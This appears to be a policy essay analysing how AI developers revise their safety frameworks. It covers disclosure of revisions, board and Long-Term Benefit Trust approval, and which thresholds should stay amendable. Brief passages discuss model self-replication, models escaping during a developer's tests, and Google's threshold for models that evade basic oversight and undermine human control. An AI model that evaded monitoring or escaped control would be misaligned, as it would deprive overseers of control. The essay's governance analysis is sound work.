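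Obsolete also corrected its article to say that a document linked from the version history did discuss the change. Anthropic had recorded the change from the start. A copy of version 2.1 from 2 April 2025, two days after that version took effect, has a change log in which Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, because capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. Anthropic had replaced the commitment with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

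The accusation that Anthropic hid the change is too strong, because the log records the removal. But the entry comes near the end of the document under the heading "Iterative Commitment", from which readers couldn't tell that the company had dropped anything. On the web page, where most readers would look, Anthropic announced the new promise without mentioning the old one. The timing made this worse, because Anthropic withdrew the promise seven weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4, when it would have had to have its ASL-4 tests ready.

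The web page and the change log also differ on version 3.1. On the page, Anthropic described two updates and said that neither significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the log, Anthropic listed three updates, including a change to how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and acknowledged that its new definition of the threshold for AI research involved "some substantive changes".

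OpenAI faced a similar complaint in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose, and it can bring out abilities that the original model did not show. Adler said that OpenAI had left this change out of its list of revisions, and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Fortune (2025) quotes him as "overall happy" to see the update.

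A list of changes can include a revision but leave out part of its effect. When Anthropic published version 2, it listed the longer interval between full assessments and gave its reason. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected to the new text's use of "routinely", a word that sets no interval. That word isn't in the list, so a reader could find the change only by comparing the two versions.

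In each of these cases, outsiders found the change because the developer had published both versions. None of the developers restored what they had removed.

### How the Midas Project tracks revisions

Somebody has to make these comparisons regularly. The Midas Project began with the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker, published in February 2025, covered sixteen signatories and reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025).

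The Watchtower dashboard now records both changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes cases in which companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules. In the Deep Think case, the group that runs Watchtower compared Google's rule on new evaluations with the model's published test scores, and asked Google whether it had published any such evaluations.

The Midas Project's comparisons work well for changes to a public text, because anyone with a saved copy can repeat them. They work much less well when a company changes its conduct without changing its text, because the group then depends on what the company chooses to tell it. The Midas Project also campaigns against the companies it tracks, so its judgement that a revision weakens a commitment carries less weight than the comparison itself.

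### What the law already requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers the frameworks of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing power. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but they do not also have to notify an agency. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At the annualized revenue of nearly $20 billion that Gallagher reported for Anthropic in early 2026, the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

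New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act largely follows California's rules on frameworks, including the 30-day deadline. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Every update must include a version number, a date and a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. The signatory must give the updated framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, within five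 business days of confirming it. It has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

| Rule | Changes covered | Deadline | Who receives them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Material | 30 days | The public | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Material | 30 days | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code | All | 5 business days | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

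The European fine is much larger, since 3% of a $20 billion turnover is $600 million. But a breach of the code is not itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the Act. The public sees the modified framework and the justification in California, but may see only part of the text in Europe, where the full version goes to the regulator.

### What a company rule would add

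These laws may not cover the best-known promises, because OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to satisfy the Californian law. If regulators accept this division, OpenAI can rewrite its definition of Critical, and Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, without a legal duty to justify the change. Each company could adopt its own rule to cover its voluntary documents.

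The commitment could also require earlier disclosure than California law does. Anthropic promptly published its 2025 footnote on insiders, which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. But a developer that waited the full 30 days the law allows could have withheld the new text until 22 days after the release.

A company rule might also outlast state laws. Gallagher reports that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement to publish frameworks. If Congress did so, American developers would be bound only by their own promises and whatever the EU requires.

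### Deciding what counts as material

The American statutes and OpenAI's own rule let the developer make the first decision about whether a revision is material. Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, but they can usually compare an error with profits. Safety frameworks have no equivalent measure, and changing a few words can matter a good deal.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, clarified its threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 had defined the threshold partly as a doubling in the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or progress itself. Anthropic chose the second meaning. A footnote in the current version gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold increase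 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the results.

In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold again so that it would not count as crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic explained in the log that in such a case the trend may well continue instead of accelerating. On its web page, it wrote only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and readers can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. Four months later, it announced that it had met the threshold. Neither revision looks like an evasion, but together they determined what meeting the threshold meant.

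A developer can avoid deciding which changes are material by publishing a marked comparison for every change, down to corrected spelling. This takes almost no effort, since software produces the comparison. But a reader may miss one important change among forty trivial ones, as happened with the promise about ASL-4. The developer should therefore begin with a list of the changes that weaken its commitments. That list would include the change to the insider footnote and the change in version 3.4 that lets Anthropic share fully unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees, where it previously had to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the change in version 3.4, the need to protect sensitive information in a growing company, and the list could include that reason.

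Some changes will be hard to classify because they loosen one requirement and tighten another. The developer can list both effects. If it lists a weakening in the wrong place, readers will be able to see the error from the comparison.

### Recording a weakening without preventing it

A company can disclose every revision and still abandon its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reports that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic explained its decision at length and still came first in the index, with a C+.

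In the earlier rough model, which uses invented numbers, weakenings cause 2.0 units of harm a year with no protection, and a compulsory delay reduces total harm to 0.84. If disclosure blocked no corrections, it would have to deter about 58% of weakenings to do as well on its own. The record of the past three years contains no evidence that disclosure deters nearly that many.

Disclosure matters more when other protections depend on it. A notice period for withdrawing a pause pledge is useless if rivals never learn of the notice, and an outside body cannot sensibly approve a revision without seeing what has changed. A marked comparison of the old and new versions also makes it much easier for employees and regulators to agree that a developer has dropped a commitment.

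Publishing revisions before they take effect also improves honest corrections. Anthropic made its two main changes in version 3.1 because readers had found the language of 3.0 unclear. Those readers saw the text only once it was in force. If Anthropic had published it a few weeks earlier, it could have clarified the meaning of "double the rate of progress" before the text took effect.

Publicity may also discourage good revisions. A company that expects a hostile article about every edit may leave a bad rule in place, or write vague rules that never need editing. Vague rules are more worrying, because the company would have no revisions to disclose. Disclosure alone can't prevent this.

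### How the rule does on the five questions

The reason for disclosing revisions does not depend on any prediction about AI, so new evidence about risk is unlikely to undermine it. Evidence could make some details dangerous to publish, such as a description of a security weakness, but a developer could withhold them and still disclose that it had changed the passage. Similarly, Anthropic must already indicate each redaction in its Risk Reports.

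An unamendable disclosure rule would matter most just before a release, when a company that wants to loosen a commitment has the most to lose from announcing the change clearly. Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4 seven weeks before a major release and narrowed its insider rule eight days before the same release.

Outsiders can detect a breach of this commitment more easily than a breach of any considered so far, because they need only compare the old and new texts with the list of revisions. They would not see a change to an internal document, which is a reason to keep important definitions in the public one.

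A mistake in the rule would do little harm. It might make the developer publish too much, or wait a few days before relaxing a requirement that no longer served a purpose. It would not delay an urgent improvement, because a framework sets a minimum and the developer can adopt a stricter safeguard before publishing the new text. In the earlier model, suppose that weakening the disclosure rule would do 4 units of harm and blocking a correction would do 1. Making the rule unamendable is then better than a delay if the rule needs correcting less often than about three times in ten years.

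A developer can most easily get around the rule by changing something other than the framework. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says is subject to change, though it promises to report changes in its Risk Reports and keep past versions online. Other documents have had less protection. In March 2026, Anthropic publicly posted a new version of its policy on reporting noncompliance that it had released internally the month before.

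A company can also avoid disclosing a revision by reinterpreting the existing text. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic said that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aim to clarify the text in the next update. The company could therefore act on a new reading before any outsider saw it. It had done something similar in 2024, when it replaced the autonomy tests specified in its first policy without revising the policy. Anthropic later disclosed this and said that the old text could be read as requiring a revision. OpenAI's narrow reading of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex became public only in the safety report for a model it was releasing.

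A disclosure rule that covers these cases could read as follows:

> The developer will publish every change to this framework, to any document that defines its terms, and to any interpretation it relies on, before the change takes effect. It will publish the old and new texts, a marked comparison, and the reason for each change in meaning, starting with changes that let it do something it could not do before or skip something it had to do. Withdrawing the framework counts as a change.

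The sentence about withdrawal matters because it would stop a developer from deleting the whole framework without first publishing its reasons. The rule should also fix a minimum period of notice, since "before" could mean an hour. The right length will depend on who has to respond, so the rule might leave it open to amendment but permanently set a floor, such as a week.

The rule is weakest on interpretations. A developer can act on a new interpretation without writing it down, and outsiders would learn of it only from staff or from an evaluator inside the company. Even so, the rule makes an unpublished interpretation a specific breach that an employee who sees it can report.

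## Approval of changes by a board or independent body

A developer that publishes every revision with its reasons can still adopt any revision it likes. A rule that gives a board or an outside body the power to reject revisions could protect every commitment in a framework at once, but the protection would depend on how well the approver does its job.

### Who may change each framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not define consultation, require a special majority, or set a minimum time for directors to study a proposal. Directors and trustees have no procedure for proposing a stricter rule, though the board could presumably tell the chief executive to propose one. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how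 to interpret the policy and needs nobody else's approval for a new interpretation.

OpenAI lets more people propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of several safety and security teams, and the general counsel. Its legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for compliance with the European code, and to the Safety and Security Committee. This committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI titled the relevant section "Update and approval process" but doesn't name anyone in it who must approve an update.

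Under version 2 of the voluntary Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, as it does for a release. The committee can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee therefore has some power, but must step in to use it. A proposed change fails if Anthropic's board does nothing, whereas a change at OpenAI stands if the committee does nothing. Part-time directors are more likely to let a change pass than to call a meeting to overturn it.

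In version 3.1 of its framework, Google promises that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review each updated version. It does not name these bodies or say whether they can reject an update.

| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who advises or reviews | Whose consent a change needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board of directors |
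| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Seven named officers or groups | Safety and Security Committee; board of OpenAI Ireland | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group; Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google 3.1 | Not stated | Unnamed governance bodies | Not stated |

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust comes closest to an independent approver. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The law allows them to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it, so it matters who chooses them.

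*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the trust, which the three helped to design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They may ask the company for information, though it can withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. The company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public.

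The Trust's main power is over the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can elect and remove a majority of the directors with a single Class T share, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Anthropic's policy also gives the Trust the powers over outside reviews and Risk Reports described earlier, regular briefings, and the right to declare the public version of a report too heavily redacted.

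The Trust can veto a Risk Report that justifies going ahead on the grounds that rivals are no safer, but it can only advise on a revision that would abolish this veto. Its other influence over revisions comes from choosing directors, and removing a director after a vote does not undo that director's vote.

In October 2026, even that influence was weaker than it looked. The board then had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The Trust had filled three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and a representative of investors. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the directors had split along these lines over a revision to the policy, Dario Amodei would have cast the deciding vote on a change he had proposed. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

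The Amodeis also have a large financial interest in the outcome. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly 1.4% of the company, or some $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for the listing. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it.

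The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters for approving revisions because many of the changes that weaken a framework are technical. Trustees judging the 2025 footnote on insiders would have depended on the staff who wrote it, unless they hired their own experts.

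### How the Trust's own powers can change

A body that approves changes is secure only if its appointment and powers are secure. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's rights. The trustees and shareholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees. Morley and colleagues called this last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority was to rise as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

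Three years later, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that would let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shares. In the post, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, and expected another amendment to the certificate just before the listing.

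Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus filed on 26 October, describes a new structure in which one Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use it. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg. The Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Class T share has no expiry date.

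Employees will receive Class E shares, which vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and says that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. If he is right, the 2023 failsafe has survived in a form that gives much of the power to people inside the company.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock to disappear or change hands, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing. If the stock passed to somebody not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But that purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, would not preserve any particular approval rule. Anthropic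 invoked much the same aim when it dropped its pause pledge.

### When the approver agrees

Anthropic's approval rule did not prevent the rewrite of February 2026. Removing the pause pledge changed the policy, so it needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's change log includes neither a vote nor the Trust's advice on version 3.0, so it doesn't show whether any director or trustee objected. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the vote or the advice.

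The directors may have found the argument for the change convincing. GovAI's researchers also came to favour it, so a fully independent body might have approved it too. An approval rule stops only changes that the approver opposes, and people will often choose an approver who thinks as they do.

The earlier model, with its invented numbers, can show how good an approver has to be. Unchecked weakenings cause 2.0 units of harm a year, and blocking every correction causes 1.2. If an approver rejects a share *a* of weakenings and a share *b* of corrections, the expected harm is 2.0(1 − a) + 1.2b. An approver that cannot tell them apart rejects both at the same rate, so the harm is 2.0 − 0.8a. This is lowest, at 1.2, when it rejects everything, which is still worse than the 0.84 expected under a compulsory delay. An approver that wrongly rejects a tenth of corrections must stop more than 64% of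 weakenings to do better than the delay.

The approver therefore needs to be both independent of management and able to understand the revision. Anthropic's staff understand the policy but work for the company, while the trustees are more independent but understand the policy less well.

### Consultation or veto

Consultation leaves the company responsible for its own policy, prevents an absent or divided adviser from holding up an urgent correction, and may let trustees speak more frankly because their advice is not binding. But a board can ignore private advice with almost no consequences. If the Trust is only consulted, it should at least publish its view before the board votes, so that the directors have to answer it.

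If the trustees have a veto, the company has to persuade them, and they can bargain. With a veto in February 2026, they might have accepted the end of the pause pledge in return for a long notice period before any further weakening. Trustees with a veto also share the blame for the changes they allow, which gives them a reason to take outside advice.

A board's formal power can still fail under pressure. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Trustees who vetoed a revision that Anthropic's employees and investors badly wanted could face a similar revolt. The risk would probably be lower, though, because refusing one change to a document is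 a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive.

### How many votes, and when

Germany requires two thirds of its legislators to amend the Basic Law, and a company could similarly require more than a simple majority of its directors. Suppose a board has seven members, and each independently votes for a weakening with probability 0.6 and for an honest correction with probability 0.9. The table shows how often each would pass and the expected harm in the model.

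| Votes needed | Weakenings approved | Corrections approved | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 71% | Over 99% | 1.42 |
| 5 of 7 | 42% | 97% | 0.87 |
| 6 of 7 | 16% | 85% | 0.50 |
| 7 of 7 | 3% | 48% | 0.68 |

With these numbers, requiring six votes does better than a compulsory delay, and unanimity does worse than six because one mistaken director can block a correction. But this result assumes that directors decide independently, and real directors hear the same presentation from the same executives. If all seven always vote together, 60% of weakenings pass whatever the threshold, and the expected harm is 1.32 in every row. Requiring a larger majority is therefore useful mainly when directors have different sources of information.

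A waiting period between a proposal and the vote gives the approver time to find such sources. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, so a month is probably long enough to examine a revision too. The same change can require both a wait and approval, because a wait can stop a weakening if the pressure for it passes, and an approver can refuse even if the pressure continues.

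A second vote tests whether the approver still agrees once circumstances have changed. Norway, for example, holds an election between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and the vote on it. A company could hold its second vote after the next Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so a second vote on the February rewrite could have come as late as August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The directors might have confirmed the rewrite anyway, but they would have had to consider whether pausing alone still seemed as pointless as it had in February.

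Requiring two votes on every revision would be excessive, since many revisions only clarify the text. A developer can require two votes only for changes that weaken its central commitments, but the approver should then decide which changes those are, because a damaging revision could go through as a clarification if the proposer decided.

### An approver outside the company

A regulator, a standards body or an independent panel would be further from the company's commercial interests than its board. Anthropic's criteria for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports could apply to such an approver with little change. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and incentives to be candid, and they must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. An approver would need more authority than these reviewers, who comment on reports.

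A regulator would have that authority and would also give the public some voice. But governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI quickly, and may press a developer to relax a rule it would otherwise have kept. A panel of experts would be less exposed to this pressure but would need funding. If the developer pays the panel, as companies pay their auditors, the panel has a reason to approve the changes the developer wants.

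Unlike a company's board, an outside body that approved changes for several developers could see when one asked to loosen a commitment because a rival had done so, and could refuse both or set them the same condition. In the pause game, each developer continues because it can't rely on the other to pause. A common approver could stop either from dropping its pledge while the other kept its own, though it would not make them pause.

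Any approver can become deadlocked or lack enough members to act. The existing text should then remain in force, because otherwise a developer could get changes through by leaving seats unfilled. The developer could still strengthen its safeguards without approval, and a substitute approver, named in advance, could decide on urgent corrections.

### Why the rule must protect itself

If Anthropic amended its policy to give the Trust a veto over any change that weakened it, the board could still delete the veto under the ordinary rule, after consulting the Trust. It could then adopt a change the Trust would have refused.

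Hungary's parliament did much the same in 2010. The constitution then required four fifths of members of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but two thirds could amend the existing one. The governing coalition, which had just over two thirds of the seats, used the two-thirds procedure to repeal the four-fifths rule. It adopted a new constitution in 2011 with the votes of its own members.

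Other constitutions have the same gap. Article V of the United States Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate but does not protect itself, so some scholars think one amendment could repeal the protection and a second could then take away the equal vote. Germany's Article 79(3) does not list itself among the matters it protects either, but German lawyers generally think legislators may not repeal it, because it would otherwise be pointless. A company has no court to infer this protection, so its rule has to state explicitly that it also protects itself.

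Philosophers of law have also asked whether an amendment rule can be used to change itself. Alf Ross argued in *Mind* in 1969 that it cannot. If two thirds of a parliament vote that future amendments will need three quarters, the new rule gets its validity from the old one but also contradicts it. Ross concluded that a more basic, unwritten norm must require people to obey the authority named in the amendment rule until that authority names a successor. H. L. A. Hart had already replied to an earlier version of the argument that the two rules do not conflict, because they apply at different times. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), Peter Suber pointed out that legal systems regularly accept such changes, and held that a rule is valid because people accept it, whether or not it can be deduced from the earlier rule.

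For a company, Suber's position is the practical one. Employees, investors and regulators will generally accept a change that followed the published procedure, including a change to the procedure. If a developer wants to prevent that, its approval rule has to apply to itself, to the approver's powers and membership, and to the withdrawal of the whole framework. For example:

> A change that lets the developer do something this framework forbids, or skip something it requires, takes effect only if an approving body consents. The body's members have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer's management cannot appoint or remove them. The body decides which changes this rule covers and publishes its decisions, votes and reasons. Changes to this rule or to the body's powers or membership also need the body's consent, as does withdrawal of the framework.

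The board could still disregard these sentences, since they would be part of a voluntary policy. They would be safer in the certificate of incorporation. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, allows a company to require the consent of one class of shares before it takes a specified action, and the Class T share already has this kind of right over its own conversion. If Anthropic also gave the share a right to refuse changes that weaken the policy, the trustees, who are outside management, could ask a court to enforce it.

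The reason for requiring a board or independent body to approve changes does not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. The pressure to evade the rule would be greatest when the developer most wanted to loosen a commitment. Outsiders could easily check compliance if the approver published its votes. An error would do more harm than under a disclosure rule, because a mistaken approver can keep a bad requirement in force. A developer could most easily evade the rule by influencing who sits on the approving body, or by giving its members too little time and information.

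The requirement of consent is therefore a better candidate for the unamendable core than the choice of approver. If Anthropic's Trust turns out to lack technical knowledge, or a competent public regulator appears, the developer should be able to transfer the power to approve changes, provided the existing approver agrees. A developer unsure about the whole arrangement could borrow the rising majority of 2023, starting with a veto that five of seven directors can override, then requiring six votes after two years and removing the override after four. Mistakes in the design would be easiest to correct early on, and the developer could not postpone the stricter stages without the approver's consent.

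## What has to stay open to revision

Most revisions that reach an approving body will concern parameters, such as a threshold's wording, a test or a time interval. Anthropic has changed nearly all of its parameters since 2023 and explained most of the changes in its log. Readers can use these explanations to consider what would have gone wrong if the company had frozen its parameters at the start, but Anthropic wrote them and had an interest in presenting each change as an improvement.

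Freezing a parameter could bar the developer from changing it at all, or only from loosening it. A ban on loosening does less harm, because the developer can still do more than the rule requires.

### Tests, intervals and margins

In its first policy, Anthropic measured a model's autonomy with placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. By October 2024, it had replaced them with tests that it thought measured the same ability better. Version 2 of the policy no longer specified tests in advance. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that a fixed test could miss a new danger or indicate danger too early. If the company had frozen its 2023 tests, it would have had to keep acting on results it no longer trusted.

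When Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, it explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of broader tests and better methods. Version 2 also called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Unlike a fixed interval, this trigger adapts to the pace of progress. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold increase a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and the developer has to test sooner without any change to the rule.

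Version 1 set a sixfold safety margin, so a model that passed its tests should still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. If scale increases ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If it increases 81-fold, the margin lasts less than five, so a model tested only every six months could pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. A permanent sixfold margin would protect people less as progress sped up, and nobody could measure it reliably, though it would have given outsiders a number to quote.

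Anthropic also dropped its rule that testers should use 1% of computing power for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. A fixed share does not ensure that testers use it well. Anthropic conceded that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Version 2 of its policy asked testers to match the effort of a potential attacker. That standard adjusts as attackers' methods improve, but outsiders can check a percentage far more easily than a comparison with a hypothetical attacker.

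The case for changing the self-replication threshold is weaker. In version 1, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would only test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold to have some trigger in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it now believed these abilities did not call for ASL-3 at that level. Keeping the old rule might have added little burden, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to its strongest model seven months later for another reason. The break-ins of 2026 have also made autonomous models look more dangerous than they did in 2024. But the ASL-3 safeguards mainly address theft and misuse, so they would have done little to contain a model that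 escaped during its developer's own tests.

### Safeguards, security levels and risk categories

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards. One possible monitoring system would have used two models that were current at the time, Claude 3 Haiku to scan conversations cheaply and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse the suspicious ones. If Anthropic had made this design permanent, it would now be using two-year-old models to detect misuse of much newer ones.

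In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it should train frontier models without live internet access, "based on the current state" of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. If those improve, the benefits of this safeguard may no longer outweigh its drawbacks.

Anthropic and Google have moved in opposite directions on protecting models from insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk, because weapons makers were more likely to get help by tricking a public model. Eleven months later, Google raised its recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Its new level, 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second level on RAND's scale, with measures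 such as dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock searches for intruders.

A frozen minimum would still have let Google exceed it, so Google's change is not an argument against freezing one. Freezing does harm when the required protection is too strong or aimed at the wrong threat. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation (training one model on another's answers) for its less capable models, which had no dangerous abilities worth copying. Google partly avoids the problem by adopting RAND's security goals without RAND's detailed benchmarks, because it expects the concrete measures to "evolve substantially".

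Risk categories have changed too. Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and declared two years later that it had met that threshold. If the original list of risks had been closed to additions, it would have missed one of the main concerns of 2026. Banning only removals would be safer, but developers still disagree about which risks belong on the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, while Google keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation that it calls exploratory. In April 2026, Google also merged misalignment with AI research, and a strict ban on removing categories might have blocked that change too.

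The merger came with Google's tracked capability levels, which sit below its critical levels and concern significant but not severe harm. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from use inside the company, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if the risk is unacceptable.

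In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomes the tracked levels because they trigger action before a risk becomes severe, but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. The researcher also calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and considers that level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right. Google will probably have to rewrite the definition, so making the first wording permanent would be a mistake.

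### Five versions of the AI research threshold

Few parameters have changed as often as Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

| Version | Date | What counted as crossing it | Difficulty that emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | One threshold covered very different levels of ability |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level research, or dramatically accelerating effective scaling | Hard to rule out the lower level |
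| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Progress or productivity? |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Unclear whether a steady pace could count |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A doubling, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to AI and likely to lead to more acceleration | Estimates of the pace are uncertain |

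Under version 2, crossing the lower threshold obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That promise was a good response to a threshold that had become hard to apply, and Anthropic could have made it even if the wording had been unamendable.

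The change from version 3.0 to 3.1 mattered more than Anthropic suggested by calling it a clarification. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, but productivity would have doubled even if the estimate were six times too high. Meanwhile, benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic had therefore probably crossed the threshold if it refers to doubled productivity, but was just about at it under the reading the company chose in April, which refers to a doubled rate of progress.

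Anthropic said that the revision better reflected its original intent, and nothing contradicts this. If version 3.0 had been unamendable, Anthropic would still have had to choose one of the readings, but it could have done so without publishing an amendment.

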